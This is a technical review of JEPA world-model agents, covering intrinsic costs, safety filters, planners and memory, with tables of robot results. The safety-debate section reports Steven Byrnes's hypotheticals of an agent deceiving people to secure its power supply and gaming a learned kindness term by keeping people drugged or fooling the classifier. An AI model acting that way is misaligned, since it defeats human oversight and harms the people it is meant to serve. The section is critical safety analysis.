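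The intrinsic cost IC is made up of drives ICᵢ, and the critic TC (trainable cost) is made up of learned predictions TCⱼ of future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights *u* and *v*, which changes the relative importance of the drives but leaves the drives themselves fixed. Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup quickly, with a joint-overload cost of 3 and an energy cost of 1, or slowly, with an overload cost of 0 and an energy cost of 2. With both weights at 1, the totals are 4 and 2, so the arm goes slowly. If the configurator lowers the overload weight to 0.2, the totals are 1.6 and 2, so the arm goes quickly. The overload term is fixed, but it protects the joint only while its weight is high enough.

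The drives LeCun proposes for a robot include equivalents of pain (too much force on a joint), hunger (a low battery) and fear (extreme heat, dangerous chemicals). A legged robot might get a low cost for standing up. Curiosity would lead the agent into varied situations, which give the world model better training data. He also suggests social drives, such as a low cost when people nearby are happy and a high one when they are in pain.

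LeCun wanted these terms closed to both training and outside modification. He hoped this would prevent a drift towards bad behaviour and what he called a kind of behavioural collapse. The comparison with an encoder's collapse is apt, because if training could adjust the pain signal to lower the cost, the easiest solution would be to turn the signal off and leave the joint overloaded.

### Rewards, needs and curiosity

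The closest thing to an intrinsic cost in common use is a hand-written reward, often a weighted sum of fixed terms. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a Dreamer 3 agent in simulation to lift a green block from between two red ones. The reward had terms for reaching and lifting the green block and a penalty for knocking over a red one. They tried a range of weights, but the agent still knocked over a red block in 18 of 50 test runs.

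A weighted sum allows this because enough progress on one term can offset a failure on another. Suppose lifting the block earns 10 points and toppling a red one loses 5. A quick grab that always lifts the block but topples a red one 36% of the time averages 8.2 points. A careful grab that topples nothing but fails to lift the block a quarter of the time averages 7.5, so the agent learns the quick one. A penalty of 20 would make the careful grab score higher. But with a penalty of 1,000, even a 1% risk of toppling a red block would bring the careful grab's average below zero, and the agent would do best not to try.

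Homeostatic reinforcement learning models rewards on bodily needs. The designer picks a target for each internal quantity, and the reward is how much closer the quantity gets to its target. If the target for a battery is 80%, charging from 50% to 60% earns 10 points, while charging from 80% to 90% loses 10. This is close to LeCun's hunger term, and the rule can stay fixed permanently. But this work mostly uses small simulated agents that learn by trial and error, and they do not plan with a JEPA.

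Some agents that train inside a world model receive curiosity bonuses. Plan2Explore, a 2020 agent related to Dreamer, trains several predictors and rewards the policy for reaching states where their predictions differ. The bonus for a given state shrinks as the predictors learn, so the cost assigned to that state changes even though the formula is fixed.

JEPA planners have no comparable curiosity drive. A theoretical paper, *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), breaks their planning cost down into distance to the goal plus a penalty for uncertainty, and finds that no current JEPA world model computes a value for exploring new states. The uncertainty penalty discourages exploration by keeping the planner to familiar situations. That is sensible when a robot has a task to complete, but it won't produce the varied data LeCun wanted from curiosity.

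### Marking off failures in the representation

Some failures are easy to see in an image but hard to write as a formula, such as a spill. Nakamura and colleagues handle them with a *latent safety filter*. They first train a classifier ℓ on labelled images, so that ℓ(*z*) is negative when the representation *z* shows a failure and positive otherwise. A second network, V, then learns whether failure is still avoidable:

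V(*z*) = min{ ℓ(*z*), maxₐ V(*z*′) },

where *z*′ is the state that the world model predicts after action *a*. Suppose a robot holds an open bag of sweets, and ℓ is 0.8. If it yanks the bag, ℓ is still 0.5 a moment later because nothing has fallen out yet, but every possible next state is a spill with ℓ = −1. V for the yanked bag is therefore −1. If lifting slowly leads to a state with V = 0.6, V for the bag at rest is min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6. The filter checks V for the state after each proposed action. It lets the slow lift through and replaces the yank with an action from a separate safety policy.

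In LeCun's terms, ℓ is an intrinsic cost with its sign reversed, and V is a critic that predicts the worst future value of ℓ instead of a sum. The important difference from his proposal is that ℓ is a network that was trained and then frozen.

On the block task, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. Nakamura and colleagues then used a filter on a real Franka arm, with DINO-WM as the world model. They had 1,300 recordings of the arm handling a bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. To test the filter on an unsafe policy, they trained one on demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed, so it learned a grasp that spills an open bag. The filter cut the policy's spills by 63.6% over 15 runs, but Skittles still fell out in about a quarter of them.

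The world model's training data limits how reliable such a filter can be. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. That error made the filter overcautious, but a world model trained without examples of bags tearing could lead a filter to class unsafe states as safe.

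*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user define failure while the robot is running by supplying an image of what to avoid, the reverse of a goal image. The filter treats every state similar enough to that image as a failure. This is more flexible than a fixed drive, but it gives the user control over the limits, which LeCun wanted to rule out.

#### Allowing for prediction errors

A planner can also enforce a learned limit while it searches for actions. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a world model in the style of LeWorldModel, froze its encoder and added a classifier for forbidden states. Their planner, SLS², uses held-out recordings to estimate how large the predictor's errors can be, and accepts a plan only if all the likely states stay within the limit.

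They compared it with their own planner without any limit, with the same planner using the limit but no margin for error (in two versions), and with Nakamura's kind of filter. The table gives the share of simulated trials in which the robot kept to the limit:

| Task and limit | No limit | Limit, no margin | Filter | SLS² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm carries a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 0% | 25–31% | 0% | 94% |
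| Two arms move a rope around an obstacle | 54% | 69–78% | 37% | 100% |
| Reacher, second joint within a narrow range | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement on the cube and rope tasks comes from the margin for error. The filter may have scored poorly partly because it didn't suit the world model, which Nath and colleagues had designed for their own planner. They also ran the rope task on real robot arms, but without the safety limit.

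### Rules in physical units

Two systems keep the rule outside the learned representation. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen LeWorldModel to park a simulated car and a tractor with a trailer. One added network converts the predicted representations into the vehicle's future position and heading, and another marks the forbidden areas in the current camera image. Geometric calculations then check whether the vehicle would collide with something, leave the parking area or jackknife, which means the trailer folds against the tractor.

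The planning cost is also hand-written, with terms for position, heading and the control commands. This is the clearest case of a JEPA planner with fixed cost terms beyond the distance to a goal image. The safety rules are hard constraints rather than terms in that sum, so progress towards the parking space cannot offset a collision.

To allow for prediction errors, Kim and colleagues ran the predictor on 1,000 held-out recordings and noted its largest error in each, scaled so that positions and angles were comparable. They took the 951st smallest of these errors as the margin and required every position within that margin of the prediction to be safe. The planner keeps a stretch of driving only if the vehicle could then brake to a stop without breaking a rule.

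They compared this with a planner that has a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle and a large penalty when the estimate is negative:

| Task, 96 trials each | Penalty: parked safely | Penalty: unsafe | Shield: parked safely | Shield: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Tractor and trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car, photorealistic scene | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

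The two planners differ in more than the shield. The full system was unsafe in 34.4% of the trailer trials when only the shield was removed, so the shield accounts for much of the improvement. Having no violations in 288 trials is a strong result, although a system with a true violation rate of 1% would also have none about one time in 18.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, separate the two jobs more sharply. Their JEPA model ranks candidate actions by predicted progress and risk, while a fixed check, written for each type of robot, rejects any action that breaks its limits. They state that the JEPA model provides no safety guarantee. Across 600 simulated episodes, adding the model's ranking to the fixed check raised task success by 7 percentage points. The check does not cover hazards missing from its model of the robot and surroundings,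 such as an unexpected load or an object in a sensor's blind spot.

Both systems run fixed rules alongside perception, a world model and an actor, but neither has LeCun's full cost module. The rules cover only physical hazards, with no curiosity or social drives, and no critic learns from them.

### Does a fixed cost make an agent safe?

LeCun presents this part of the design as a way to make AI safe. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides of a Harvard lecture, he promises "steerable and safe" systems. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts safety by design with the fine-tuning of language models. When Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own idea. According to Crest Africa, he wants AI systems built so that they can act only toward goals that people set, within guardrails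 that include submission to humans, empathy and simple rules such as not running people over.

LeCun argues that fine-tuning adjusts a model on examples without controlling its behaviour in other situations, whereas an agent that acts only by minimizing a cost has to take the guardrail into account every time it plans. He also considers an objective more robust than a programmed behaviour, because the agent can find another way to meet the objective when conditions change.

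The argument shows that the agent will consult the guardrail, but not that the guardrail measures the right thing. Ivan Vendrov points out in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* that LeCun leaves the content of the guardrail terms unspecified.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes this objection most forcefully in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes first argues that several of the listed drives work against human control. A capable agent that dislikes a low battery, and expects that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply, perhaps by persuading or deceiving them. Removing this drive wouldn't help much, because control over one's situation is useful for almost any goal.

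Byrnes's second argument concerns the kind drives. No sensor measures joy, so he considers the most obvious way to build the term, in which people rate video clips for whether the humans in them are happy or in pain, a network learns the ratings, and the designers freeze the network. An agent could score very well on that term by keeping people drugged and grateful. It would also search for whatever the network rates highly, including odd inputs that fool it. The critic has the same weakness, since it must judge plans unlike anything the agent has met.

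The more plans a planner searches, the more likely it is to find an unsafe one that its classifier wrongly approves. Suppose the classifier approves 1% of unsafe plans, and the planner considers 100 unsafe plans that would outscore the safe ones if approved. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Kim and colleagues' learned penalty may have had a similar problem, since an optimistic estimate near an obstacle can make an unsafe manoeuvre look acceptable.

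LeCun has answered such worries in general terms. He argues that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which an AI would have only if somebody built it in. But Byrnes's battery example doesn't need that drive, only a goal and the ability to plan for it. LeCun also argues that safety will come from engineering. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares AI to aeroplanes, which careful design and regulation have made safe.

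The two sides disagree most about whether engineers can find and fix the failures in time. For a robot arm or a parked car they plausibly can, and Kim's results are consistent with LeCun's view. Even there, the guarantee is a probability of at least 95% that a plan carried out without replanning breaks no rule. It also assumes that obstacles stay still, so it would not cover LeCun's example of not running people over. Byrnes is concerned with systems that can invent technology and out-plan their overseers. He doubts that a working test case would be enough to fix those, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on inputs that an optimizer has picked to exploit it. He grants that the existence of kind humans suggests there may be a solution, but he wants researchers to find it before they build the rest. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes,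 proposes changes to the architecture that might answer his objections.

### When the encoder changes

In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader noted that the intrinsic cost would take the agent's learned representation as input, not raw video. Byrnes asked how the cost could stay fixed while the representation kept changing.

Klindt and colleagues' theorem makes the problem concrete. Even in the ideal case, LeJEPA recovers the true state only up to a rotation or reflection, and nothing in its loss prefers one rotation to another. Suppose the state of a cup is its tilt and its height, both measured from their averages, and the first encoder outputs them in that order. A designer who wants to prevent spills sets the intrinsic cost to the square of the first number. After retraining, the encoder might output the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as (−height, tilt):

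| Cup | Tilt | Height | Cost before retraining | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, held high | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Tipped, at average height | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The cost function hasn't changed, but it now penalizes lifting the cup and ignores spilling. The new encoder does as well as the old one on every training measure. Goal-image costs avoid this problem because the same encoder processes both the goal and the current image, and rotating both representations doesn't change the distance between them.

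Nath's and Kim's systems both avoid the difficulty by freezing the encoder. But then perception can't improve after the designer has written the cost, and LeCun also wants the configurator to adjust perception for each task. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested treating "fixed" as a matter of degree, with the world model changing slowly enough for people to check the cost against it.

A sensor can directly measure battery charge or the load on a joint, but only in the present. A planner also needs the cost of future states, which the world model predicts as representations, so a network has to translate those representations back into charge or force. Kim and colleagues' motion predictor does this for position and heading. If they retrained the encoder, they would also have to retrain the predictor and measure its errors again, although the geometric rules could stay the same. A drive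 such as empathy has no physical quantity to translate back to, so after retraining the encoder, designers would have to relabel examples or check that the old classifier still recognized distress.

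## Actor: finding the actions

The cost only scores states, so the actor has to find actions that lead to states with a low cost. LeCun's April 2022 slides describe its job as "Find optimal action sequences." He designed every module to be differentiable so that the actor could find those sequences by following gradients. Most JEPA planners that have controlled a robot instead sample sequences at random and refine the best ones.

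### Search by sampling

The usual method is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It keeps a bell curve for every number in the action sequence, starting with mean 0 and a wide spread, and repeats five steps:

1. Sample a batch of action sequences from the bell curves.
2. Simulate each sequence with the world model.
3. Compute the cost of each predicted result.
4. Keep the cheapest few, called the elites.
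5. Refit the curves, so that their means and spreads match those of the elites.

After a fixed number of rounds, the planner returns the final means as its plan.

Suppose a robot arm should push a cup 6 centimetres to the right in a single move, and the cost is the square of the distance left. The curve starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the planner draws six moves:

| Move (cm) | −7 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
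|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 169 | 81 | 36 | 16 | 1 | 9 |

If it keeps two elites, they are 5 and 9. The new mean is 7 and the new standard deviation is 2, so the next six draws will mostly fall between 3 and 11. If that round's elites are 5.8 and 6.4, the mean becomes 6.1 and the standard deviation 0.3.

A closely related method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), keeps every sample and weights each one by exp(−cost/τ), where a smaller τ gives the lowest-cost samples more influence. With τ = 10, the six draws above would give a new mean of about 5.6.

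For LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues sample 300 action sequences per round and keep the best 30. They run 30 rounds on Push-T, so each plan there requires simulating 9,000 sequences. They also warn that CEM may not find the best plan. If the first sequences kept cluster around a mediocre plan, the sampling spread narrows around it and later rounds sample few alternatives.

Random sampling is less likely to find good actions when plans are long or each action has many numbers. Each V-JEPA 2-AC action has 7 numbers, and a random draw has the right sign in all 7 about one time in 128. CEM can make progress without a perfect draw, but it needs some draws that are usefully better than the rest.

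### Planning by gradient

A gradient planner starts from one random sequence of actions, simulates it, and works out how a small change to each action would affect the cost. It then shifts all the actions a little in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. In the toy example, the cost has a slope of −12 at a move of 0, so with a step size of 0.1 the planner changes the move to 1.2, then to 2.16, and so on towards 6. Each round takes one simulation and one backward pass, however many numbers the plan contains.

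Gradient-based planning gets stuck where the cost is flat or has a dip that isn't the lowest. Suppose a finger is 5 centimetres from the cup it needs to push, and the cost depends only on the cup's position. Moving the finger a millimetre doesn't change the cost, so the slope is zero and the planner has no direction to follow. A planner that samples actions might try a long push that reaches the cup.

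Errors in the model cause a second problem. If the predictor wrongly outputs "cup on the tray" for a violent movement that no recording contains, the gradient can lead straight to that movement. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured this in a simulated maze in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, which LeCun co-authored. They subtracted the model's predicted distance to the goal from the true distance after running the plan. This gap kept growing during gradient planning, because the predicted distance fell and the true one did not. With CEM there was almost no gap.

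They tried two ways of retraining the predictor, which was DINO-WM's. The first ran the gradient planner's own plans in the simulator and added the real outcomes to the training data. The second, *adversarial* training, needs no simulator. For each recorded step from *s* to *s*′ with action *a*, it finds the small changes δ that make the prediction worst, and trains the predictor to be right anyway:

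min over the predictor's weights of the average of max over δ of ‖Pred(*s* + δₛ, *a* + δₐ) − *s*′‖².

Nearby actions then give similar predictions, which smooths out many of the dips. Changes that are too large hurt performance, presumably because the predictor then learns to ignore real differences between actions. The success rates were:

| Task | CEM | Gradient | Gradient, planner's own plans added | Gradient, adversarial training |
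|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 92% | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 92% | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Wall | 82% | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Reacher | 66% | 42% | not tested | 76% |

Adding the planner's own plans helped only in the maze, so a lack of training data for unfamiliar states is probably not the main cause. The adversarially trained model matched or beat CEM on all four tasks in about a tenth of the time. The method also did well on recordings of human movement, where each action has 48 numbers. There, CEM was worse than either gradient planner at the longest horizon. Agrawal and colleagues have not run the method on a robot.

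*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) changes the planner instead. It optimizes the intermediate states of a plan along with the actions, and penalizes states that differ from the predictor's output. The planner can then work on all the steps in parallel, and random noise in the states helps it escape poor local minima. On long tasks it beat CEM and ordinary gradient descent in success rate and speed.

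This fits with Terver and colleagues' finding that plain gradient planning failed in mazes, and with its improvement once the representation was straightened. Gradient planning, LeCun's preferred method, seems to work when the predictor, the representation or the search has been adapted to it, and differentiable modules alone are not enough.

### How long a plan takes

Assran and colleagues timed CEM on one consumer graphics card (an RTX 4090). Choosing one action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 4 minutes with Cosmos, the video-generation model. Both planned one step ahead and ran ten rounds, but V-JEPA 2-AC simulated 800 candidates per round and Cosmos only 80. Each candidate therefore took about 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and about 300 with Cosmos, roughly 150 times as long.

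V-JEPA 2-AC makes one decision every 16 seconds. The pick-and-place schedule has 18 steps, so it spends nearly 5 minutes planning for one cup, and Cosmos would need more than an hour. The arm stands still during planning, which is fine when nothing else on the table moves but wouldn't be if the cup were rolling. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) gives reported rates of 1 to 5 decisions a second for RT-2, an early vision-language-action model, and 30 to 100 a second for some policies that generate a whole run of movements at once.

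LeWorldModel's 48-fold speed-up is relative to DINO-WM, another model that predicts representations. Maes and colleagues report that a full plan takes less than a second. That is fast enough for some slow robot tasks, but they measured it only in simulation, which pauses during planning. The agent also carries out all 25 time steps of a plan before it observes its surroundings again, so it can be slow to react even when it plans quickly.

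Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, report a much longer CEM time for the same model, about 33.7 seconds averaged over four tasks. The two figures probably count different amounts of work, so neither should be read as a robot's reaction time. Gao and Xu cut the time to 16.1 seconds, and raised success, by predicting the state after a sequence of actions in a single step. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, predict all steps of a plan in parallel and report that CEM runs more than three times as fast as with LeWorldModel.

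*Fast-JEPA* (2026) adds a benchmark with changing conditions, deadlines and delayed responses, which is closer to what a robot faces. Its method succeeded on 96.5% of the standard tasks, 87.7% of those with deadlines and 73.8% of those with altered conditions.

### Compiling plans into a policy

Planning every move is slow, so LeCun's 2022 design has the Mode-1 policy network copy Mode-2 plans, much as MuZero's policy learns from its search. If the planner settles on the actions *ă*[t], training adjusts the policy network A to lower

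Σₜ D(*ă*[t], A(*s*[t])),

where D measures how far apart two actions are. Assran and colleagues list a related idea, a policy trained inside the world model to give the planner a starting point, as future work.

*PlayPolicy* (2026), a system for dexterous robot manipulation, has the closest match to LeCun's procedure. It starts from a recorded history *h* and a goal *g*, runs model-predictive control inside its learned world model, and uses the model's predictions in place of new camera images. Every time the planner picks a run of actions *â*, the procedure stores it, and a policy π then learns to copy it by lowering the average of

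−ln π(*â* | *h*, *g*).

The robot does not have to move while this data accumulates. The loss also trains the policy to output a probability distribution over actions. If the planner goes left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, a flexible enough distribution can keep both routes, whereas a policy trained on squared differences would average them and head for the obstacle. The policy still inherits the model's mistakes, because the planner used the model to choose every example.

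Several JEPA systems from 2026 also train a network to replace some or all of the search, but they don't train it on the planner's choices. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* trains a network on the actions in LeWorldModel's recordings. The network takes the current and goal representations and outputs an action without a planner. *LePlanner* trains a controller through a frozen world model, rewarding it for reaching the goal and staying there. The controller then improves each plan a fixed number of times. This comes close to LeCun's aim because the controller learns from the model's cost, but it has no finished plan to copy.

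Other systems use a policy to propose actions and the world model to choose among them. *LeFlow* (2026) generates whole paths of representations from start to goal, converts them to actions, and simulates the actions in LeWorldModel to see which end near the goal. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) trains a proposer for each level of H-JEPA, partly on recorded actions and partly on the model's predicted cost.

The same division of labour exists outside the JEPA family. *Latent Policy Steering with Embodiment-Agnostic Pretrained World Models* (2025) uses a Dreamer-style model and a learned value to steer a policy that imitates people. *Back on Track* (2026) samples only around the action that the robot's policy already suggests, because implausible actions produce prediction errors that a planner can exploit. According to the paper, this reduces the problem but does not remove it.

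### CriticJEPA: ranking plans instead of optimizing them

*CriticJEPA: World Models Are Better Critics Than Optimizers* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ranking candidate plans can be safer than following a gradient. A plan's predicted cost is its true cost minus an error ε, which is positive when the model is too optimistic. If ε is 3 for every candidate, true costs of 4, 9 and 16 become predicted costs of 1, 6 and 13, and the ranking is still correct. But gradient descent on the predicted cost pushes toward both a lower true cost and a higher ε, so it favors plans whose cost the model underestimates most.

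("Critic" here only means that the model ranks plans by their predicted distance to the goal. Liu and colleagues train no network to predict future cost, so this is not a critic in LeCun's sense.)

They tested the argument on a frozen three-level H-JEPA in the ant maze, whose own planner uses up to 90 gradient steps. Over 720 situations, the true error after carrying out the actions fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling. In a second test they reset the simulator to the same state and ran eight plans from each of three sources:

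| Source of the plans | Rank correlation, predicted and true error | Model picked the best of eight | True error of its pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 |
| CriticJEPA's proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 |

Picking at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so the model couldn't rank the plans from its own gradient search at all. This may be partly because each plan was already the best one a search had found, which leaves smaller differences between them. The model ranked recorded actions most accurately, but this was of little use because those actions ended furthest from the goal. Liu and colleagues had chosen them without regard to the goal.

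#### Design and results

CriticJEPA adds a proposer to every level of H-JEPA and leaves the world model unchanged. The proposer takes four steps to turn random noise into a plan, given the current state and the goal. It trains without a reward, because any recorded stretch of movement correctly shows how to reach the state where it ended. The world model simulates all the proposed plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The upper levels pass subgoals down as in H-JEPA.

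An optional step first improves each proposal with a few gradient updates on

C(*a*) + (0.1/*d*) ‖*a* − *a*(proposal)‖²,

where C is H-JEPA's own planning cost and *d* is the number of values in the plan. The second term keeps the plan near the proposal, where the model's predictions are more likely to hold.

Liu and colleagues ran 450 ant-maze trials across three separately trained world models, and 150 more on tasks that they generated after finishing the method. Computation is in trillions of arithmetic operations per trial:

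| Planner | Standard tasks | New tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's gradient search | 67.6% | 74.7% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no ranking | 44.7% | 45.3% | 0.25 |
| Proposals with ranking | 78.7% | 87.3% | 1.62 |
| Proposals, five gradient steps, ranking | 89.1% | 92.0% | 5.11 |

Ranking therefore adds a lot in the maze. It added nothing on OGBench-Cube or in the four-room task, where a single proposal succeeded every time. H-JEPA's search solved only about half of the Cube tasks, so the proposer learned better actions from the recordings alone than the search could find. On Push-T, the best version reached 57.3% with two levels, against 43.3% for H-JEPA. With three levels, where the hierarchy had trained on too little data, it reached only 22.7%, against 9.3% for H-JEPA.

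All of these tests were in simulation, and Liu and colleagues count arithmetic operations rather than seconds, so it isn't known how quickly a robot could plan this way. The subtitle also overstates the case a little, because a short gradient search from a good starting point still beat ranking alone in the maze. With one world model and a fixed number of proposals, two gradient steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%, and twenty steps gave 90.7%.

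## Short-term memory

LeCun's planning cycle ends by storing the states and their costs in short-term memory. Most JEPA planners skip this step. They plan from the newest camera image and a goal, act, and plan again from the next image.

In the 2022 paper, the short-term memory keeps a record of the state of the world, which the world model reads and updates as it makes predictions or fills in missing information. The memory also stores past states with their costs, and the critic learns from these.

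### A table the agent can write to

Neural networks usually pass along the state of the world as one long list of numbers. LeCun considers this inefficient because an action tends to change only a small part of the world. If someone moves a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, only the bottle and the two rooms change. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts all of the roughly 360,000 numbers in its state at every step, even when a robot arm has moved only one cup.

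He proposes a key-value memory instead. Each entry *j* has a key *k*ⱼ, which identifies a thing, and a value *v*ⱼ, which describes its present state. To look something up, the world model sends a query *q*, and the memory does the following:

1. It compares the query with every key, which gives the scores *m*ⱼ = Match(*k*ⱼ, *q*).
2. It turns the scores into weights, *c*ⱼ = exp(*m*ⱼ) / (γ + Σₖ exp(*m*ₖ)), where γ is a positive constant (not the discount).
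3. It returns the weighted sum of the values, Mem(*q*) = Σⱼ *c*ⱼ*v*ⱼ.

To write a new value *r*, the memory computes the weights in the same way and then changes each entry to

*c*ⱼ*r* + (1 − *c*ⱼ)*v*ⱼ.

(LeCun describes Match as a measure of dissimilarity, but his example formula gives the highest score the largest weight, so the score has to rise with similarity.)

Suppose the memory has entries for the bottle, the kitchen and the dining room, and γ is 1. The table gives made-up scores for two queries, one for the bottle and one for an umbrella that the agent has never met:

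| Entry | Score for the bottle | Weight | Score for the umbrella | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 5 | 0.980 | −5 | 0.007 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.007 | −5 | 0.007 |
| Dining room | 0 | 0.007 | −5 | 0.007 |

Suppose the bottle's value is (1, 0) when the bottle is in the kitchen and (0, 1) when it is in the dining room. Writing (0, 1) with a weight of 0.98 changes (1, 0) to (0.02, 0.98), and the other two entries move less than 1% of the way towards the new value. Two more writes remove the bottle from the kitchen's contents and add it to the dining room's.

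The umbrella's weights add up to 0.02, so the memory creates a new entry. Without γ, each weight would be a third, and the write would spoil all three existing entries. The memory can store something new from a single observation, and gradients can pass through it because every step except creating an entry is differentiable.

### The store for the critic

For the second job, the memory holds triplets of a time, a state and that state's intrinsic cost. The states can come from the camera or from the world model's simulations.

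The replay buffer, which stores past experience to sample from during training, has for years given reinforcement learning a working counterpart to LeCun's short-term memory. MuZero learns from stored games and Dreamer from stored episodes, both using rewards where LeCun uses costs. These agents therefore have the store that LeCun's critic learns from, connected to a world model, a critic and an actor. But they use it for training, while LeCun also wanted the policy network to use the memory as it acts, for example to look up an action that suits the current state.

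JEPA planners mostly learn from a fixed set of recordings and have no intrinsic cost, so they have no states paired with intrinsic costs to store. If an agent did store such pairs, retraining its encoder would make the stored states incompatible with new ones.

### A few frames of context

To keep a record of the world, most systems use a short run of recent frames or a recurrent state like Dreamer's.

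| System | How much of the past it uses |
|---|---|
| MuZero | The last 8 positions in Go, the last 32 frames in Atari |
| Dreamer 3 | A recurrent state of fixed size |
| Terver and colleagues' models | Best with 3 frames in training in simulation and 5 on robot recordings; 2 when planning |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | At most 16 frames (4 seconds) in training |
| RoboJEPA | At most 8 earlier steps |

Terver and colleagues used four frames a second for the robot recordings, so a five-frame window covers a little over a second. When they planned with a longer context than the predictor had trained on, its predictions degraded rapidly.

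A planner remembers even less than these short windows suggest. In their tests, each plan starts from the encoding of one real frame, and every later frame in the window is the predictor's output. Masip and colleagues describe planning with LeWorldModel in the same way. So camera images from before the latest one don't affect the plan.

As a result, the planner can't determine how fast things are moving. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) calls this a velocity blind spot and compares several remedies, including extra frames and a recurrent state. Its own method, TI-JEPA, needs neither when the agent acts, and closes much of the gap to a planner that is given the true velocity.

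A model can estimate velocity from two frames, but remembering something from a minute ago is harder. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Embodied AI Agents*, an overview of Meta's research. A recurrent state has to take in new information without losing the old. A transformer's cache, which holds its stored intermediate results, keeps everything but grows in proportion to time. With V-JEPA 2-AC's grid of 256 cells per frame, one minute at four frames a second would come to 61,440 cells. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues conclude that agents still need a new kind of memory, which they call episodic, that grows more slowly than the experience it covers.

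### The closed drawer

Suppose a robot watches somebody put a key into one of three identical drawers and close it. A minute later, the robot has to fetch the key. The current image is the same whichever drawer holds the key, so a planner that uses only this image and the goal can't tell which one to open. Adding a few seconds of context or a more accurate predictor doesn't help.

In control theory, an agent in this position acts on a belief state, which *VJEPA* writes as

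*b*[t](*s*) = p(*s*[t] = *s* | *x*[1], …, *x*[t], *a*[1], …, *a*[t−1]).

The belief state is the probability of each possible true state given every observation *x* and action *a* so far. The robot's belief state would put nearly all the probability on the drawer it saw the person use.

Partial memory is also useful. If the robot closes each drawer after looking inside, the average number of drawers it opens depends on what it remembers:

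| What the robot remembers | Drawers opened, on average |
|---|---|
| Where the key went | 1 |
| Only which drawers it has already opened | 2 |
| Nothing, and it picks at random | 3 |

A robot that remembers nothing and always makes the same choice from the same image does worse than any of these. It starts with an empty drawer two times out of three, and then keeps opening that drawer.

### What V-JEPA 2 predicts about a hidden ball

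In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2's predictor keeps track of objects that go out of sight. They rendered a ball rolling across a textured background, then hid the strip along its path. For each scene they made two versions that differ only inside the strip, one where the ball rolls on and one where it vanishes. They then checked which version's representation was closer to the prediction for the hidden strip.

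The figures below are the percentage of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball. For the stationary ball, they are averages starting about half a second after the ball is hidden.

| V-JEPA 2 model | Moving ball, just hidden | Moving ball, 0.27 s later | Stationary ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (ViT-L) | 58% | 0% | 16% |
| Huge (ViT-H) | 92% | 0% | 41% |
| Giant (ViT-g) | 98% | 17% | 13% |

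Copying the last view of the stationary ball would have scored 97% to 98%. But when Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the remaining picture, as in V-JEPA 2's pretraining, the Huge model kept the moving ball in memory for 1.1 seconds. The other two models still lost it almost at once.

The loss happens in the predictor. When a box closed over the ball, a probe could read the box's contents from the encoder's output 91% to 100% of the time over the next 3.5 seconds, because the encoder processes the whole clip, including the frames before the box closed. The same probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs half a second after the box closed. Radha and Goktas found a similar pattern in their smaller models. Their density-matrix predictor and the ordinary ones started from equally informative encodings, but over a few steps without new observations, a probe's accuracy (R²) fell by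 less than 10 points for theirs and by 41 and 68 points for the others.

Xie and Alanwar fixed the failure for containers with 3,000 steps of extra training on synthetic scenes of balls in boxes, which raised the score from 5% to 100%. The retrained predictor correctly scored 0% in two control tests, one where the box had never held a ball and one where the ball left the frame as the box closed. The failure therefore comes from the predictor's training data and doesn't rule out predicting in representation space. The extra training also raised the Huge model's score on IntPhys, a standard test of intuitive physics, from 84.2% to 93.3%, but so did training without containers. A good IntPhys score is therefore poor evidence that a model remembers hidden objects.

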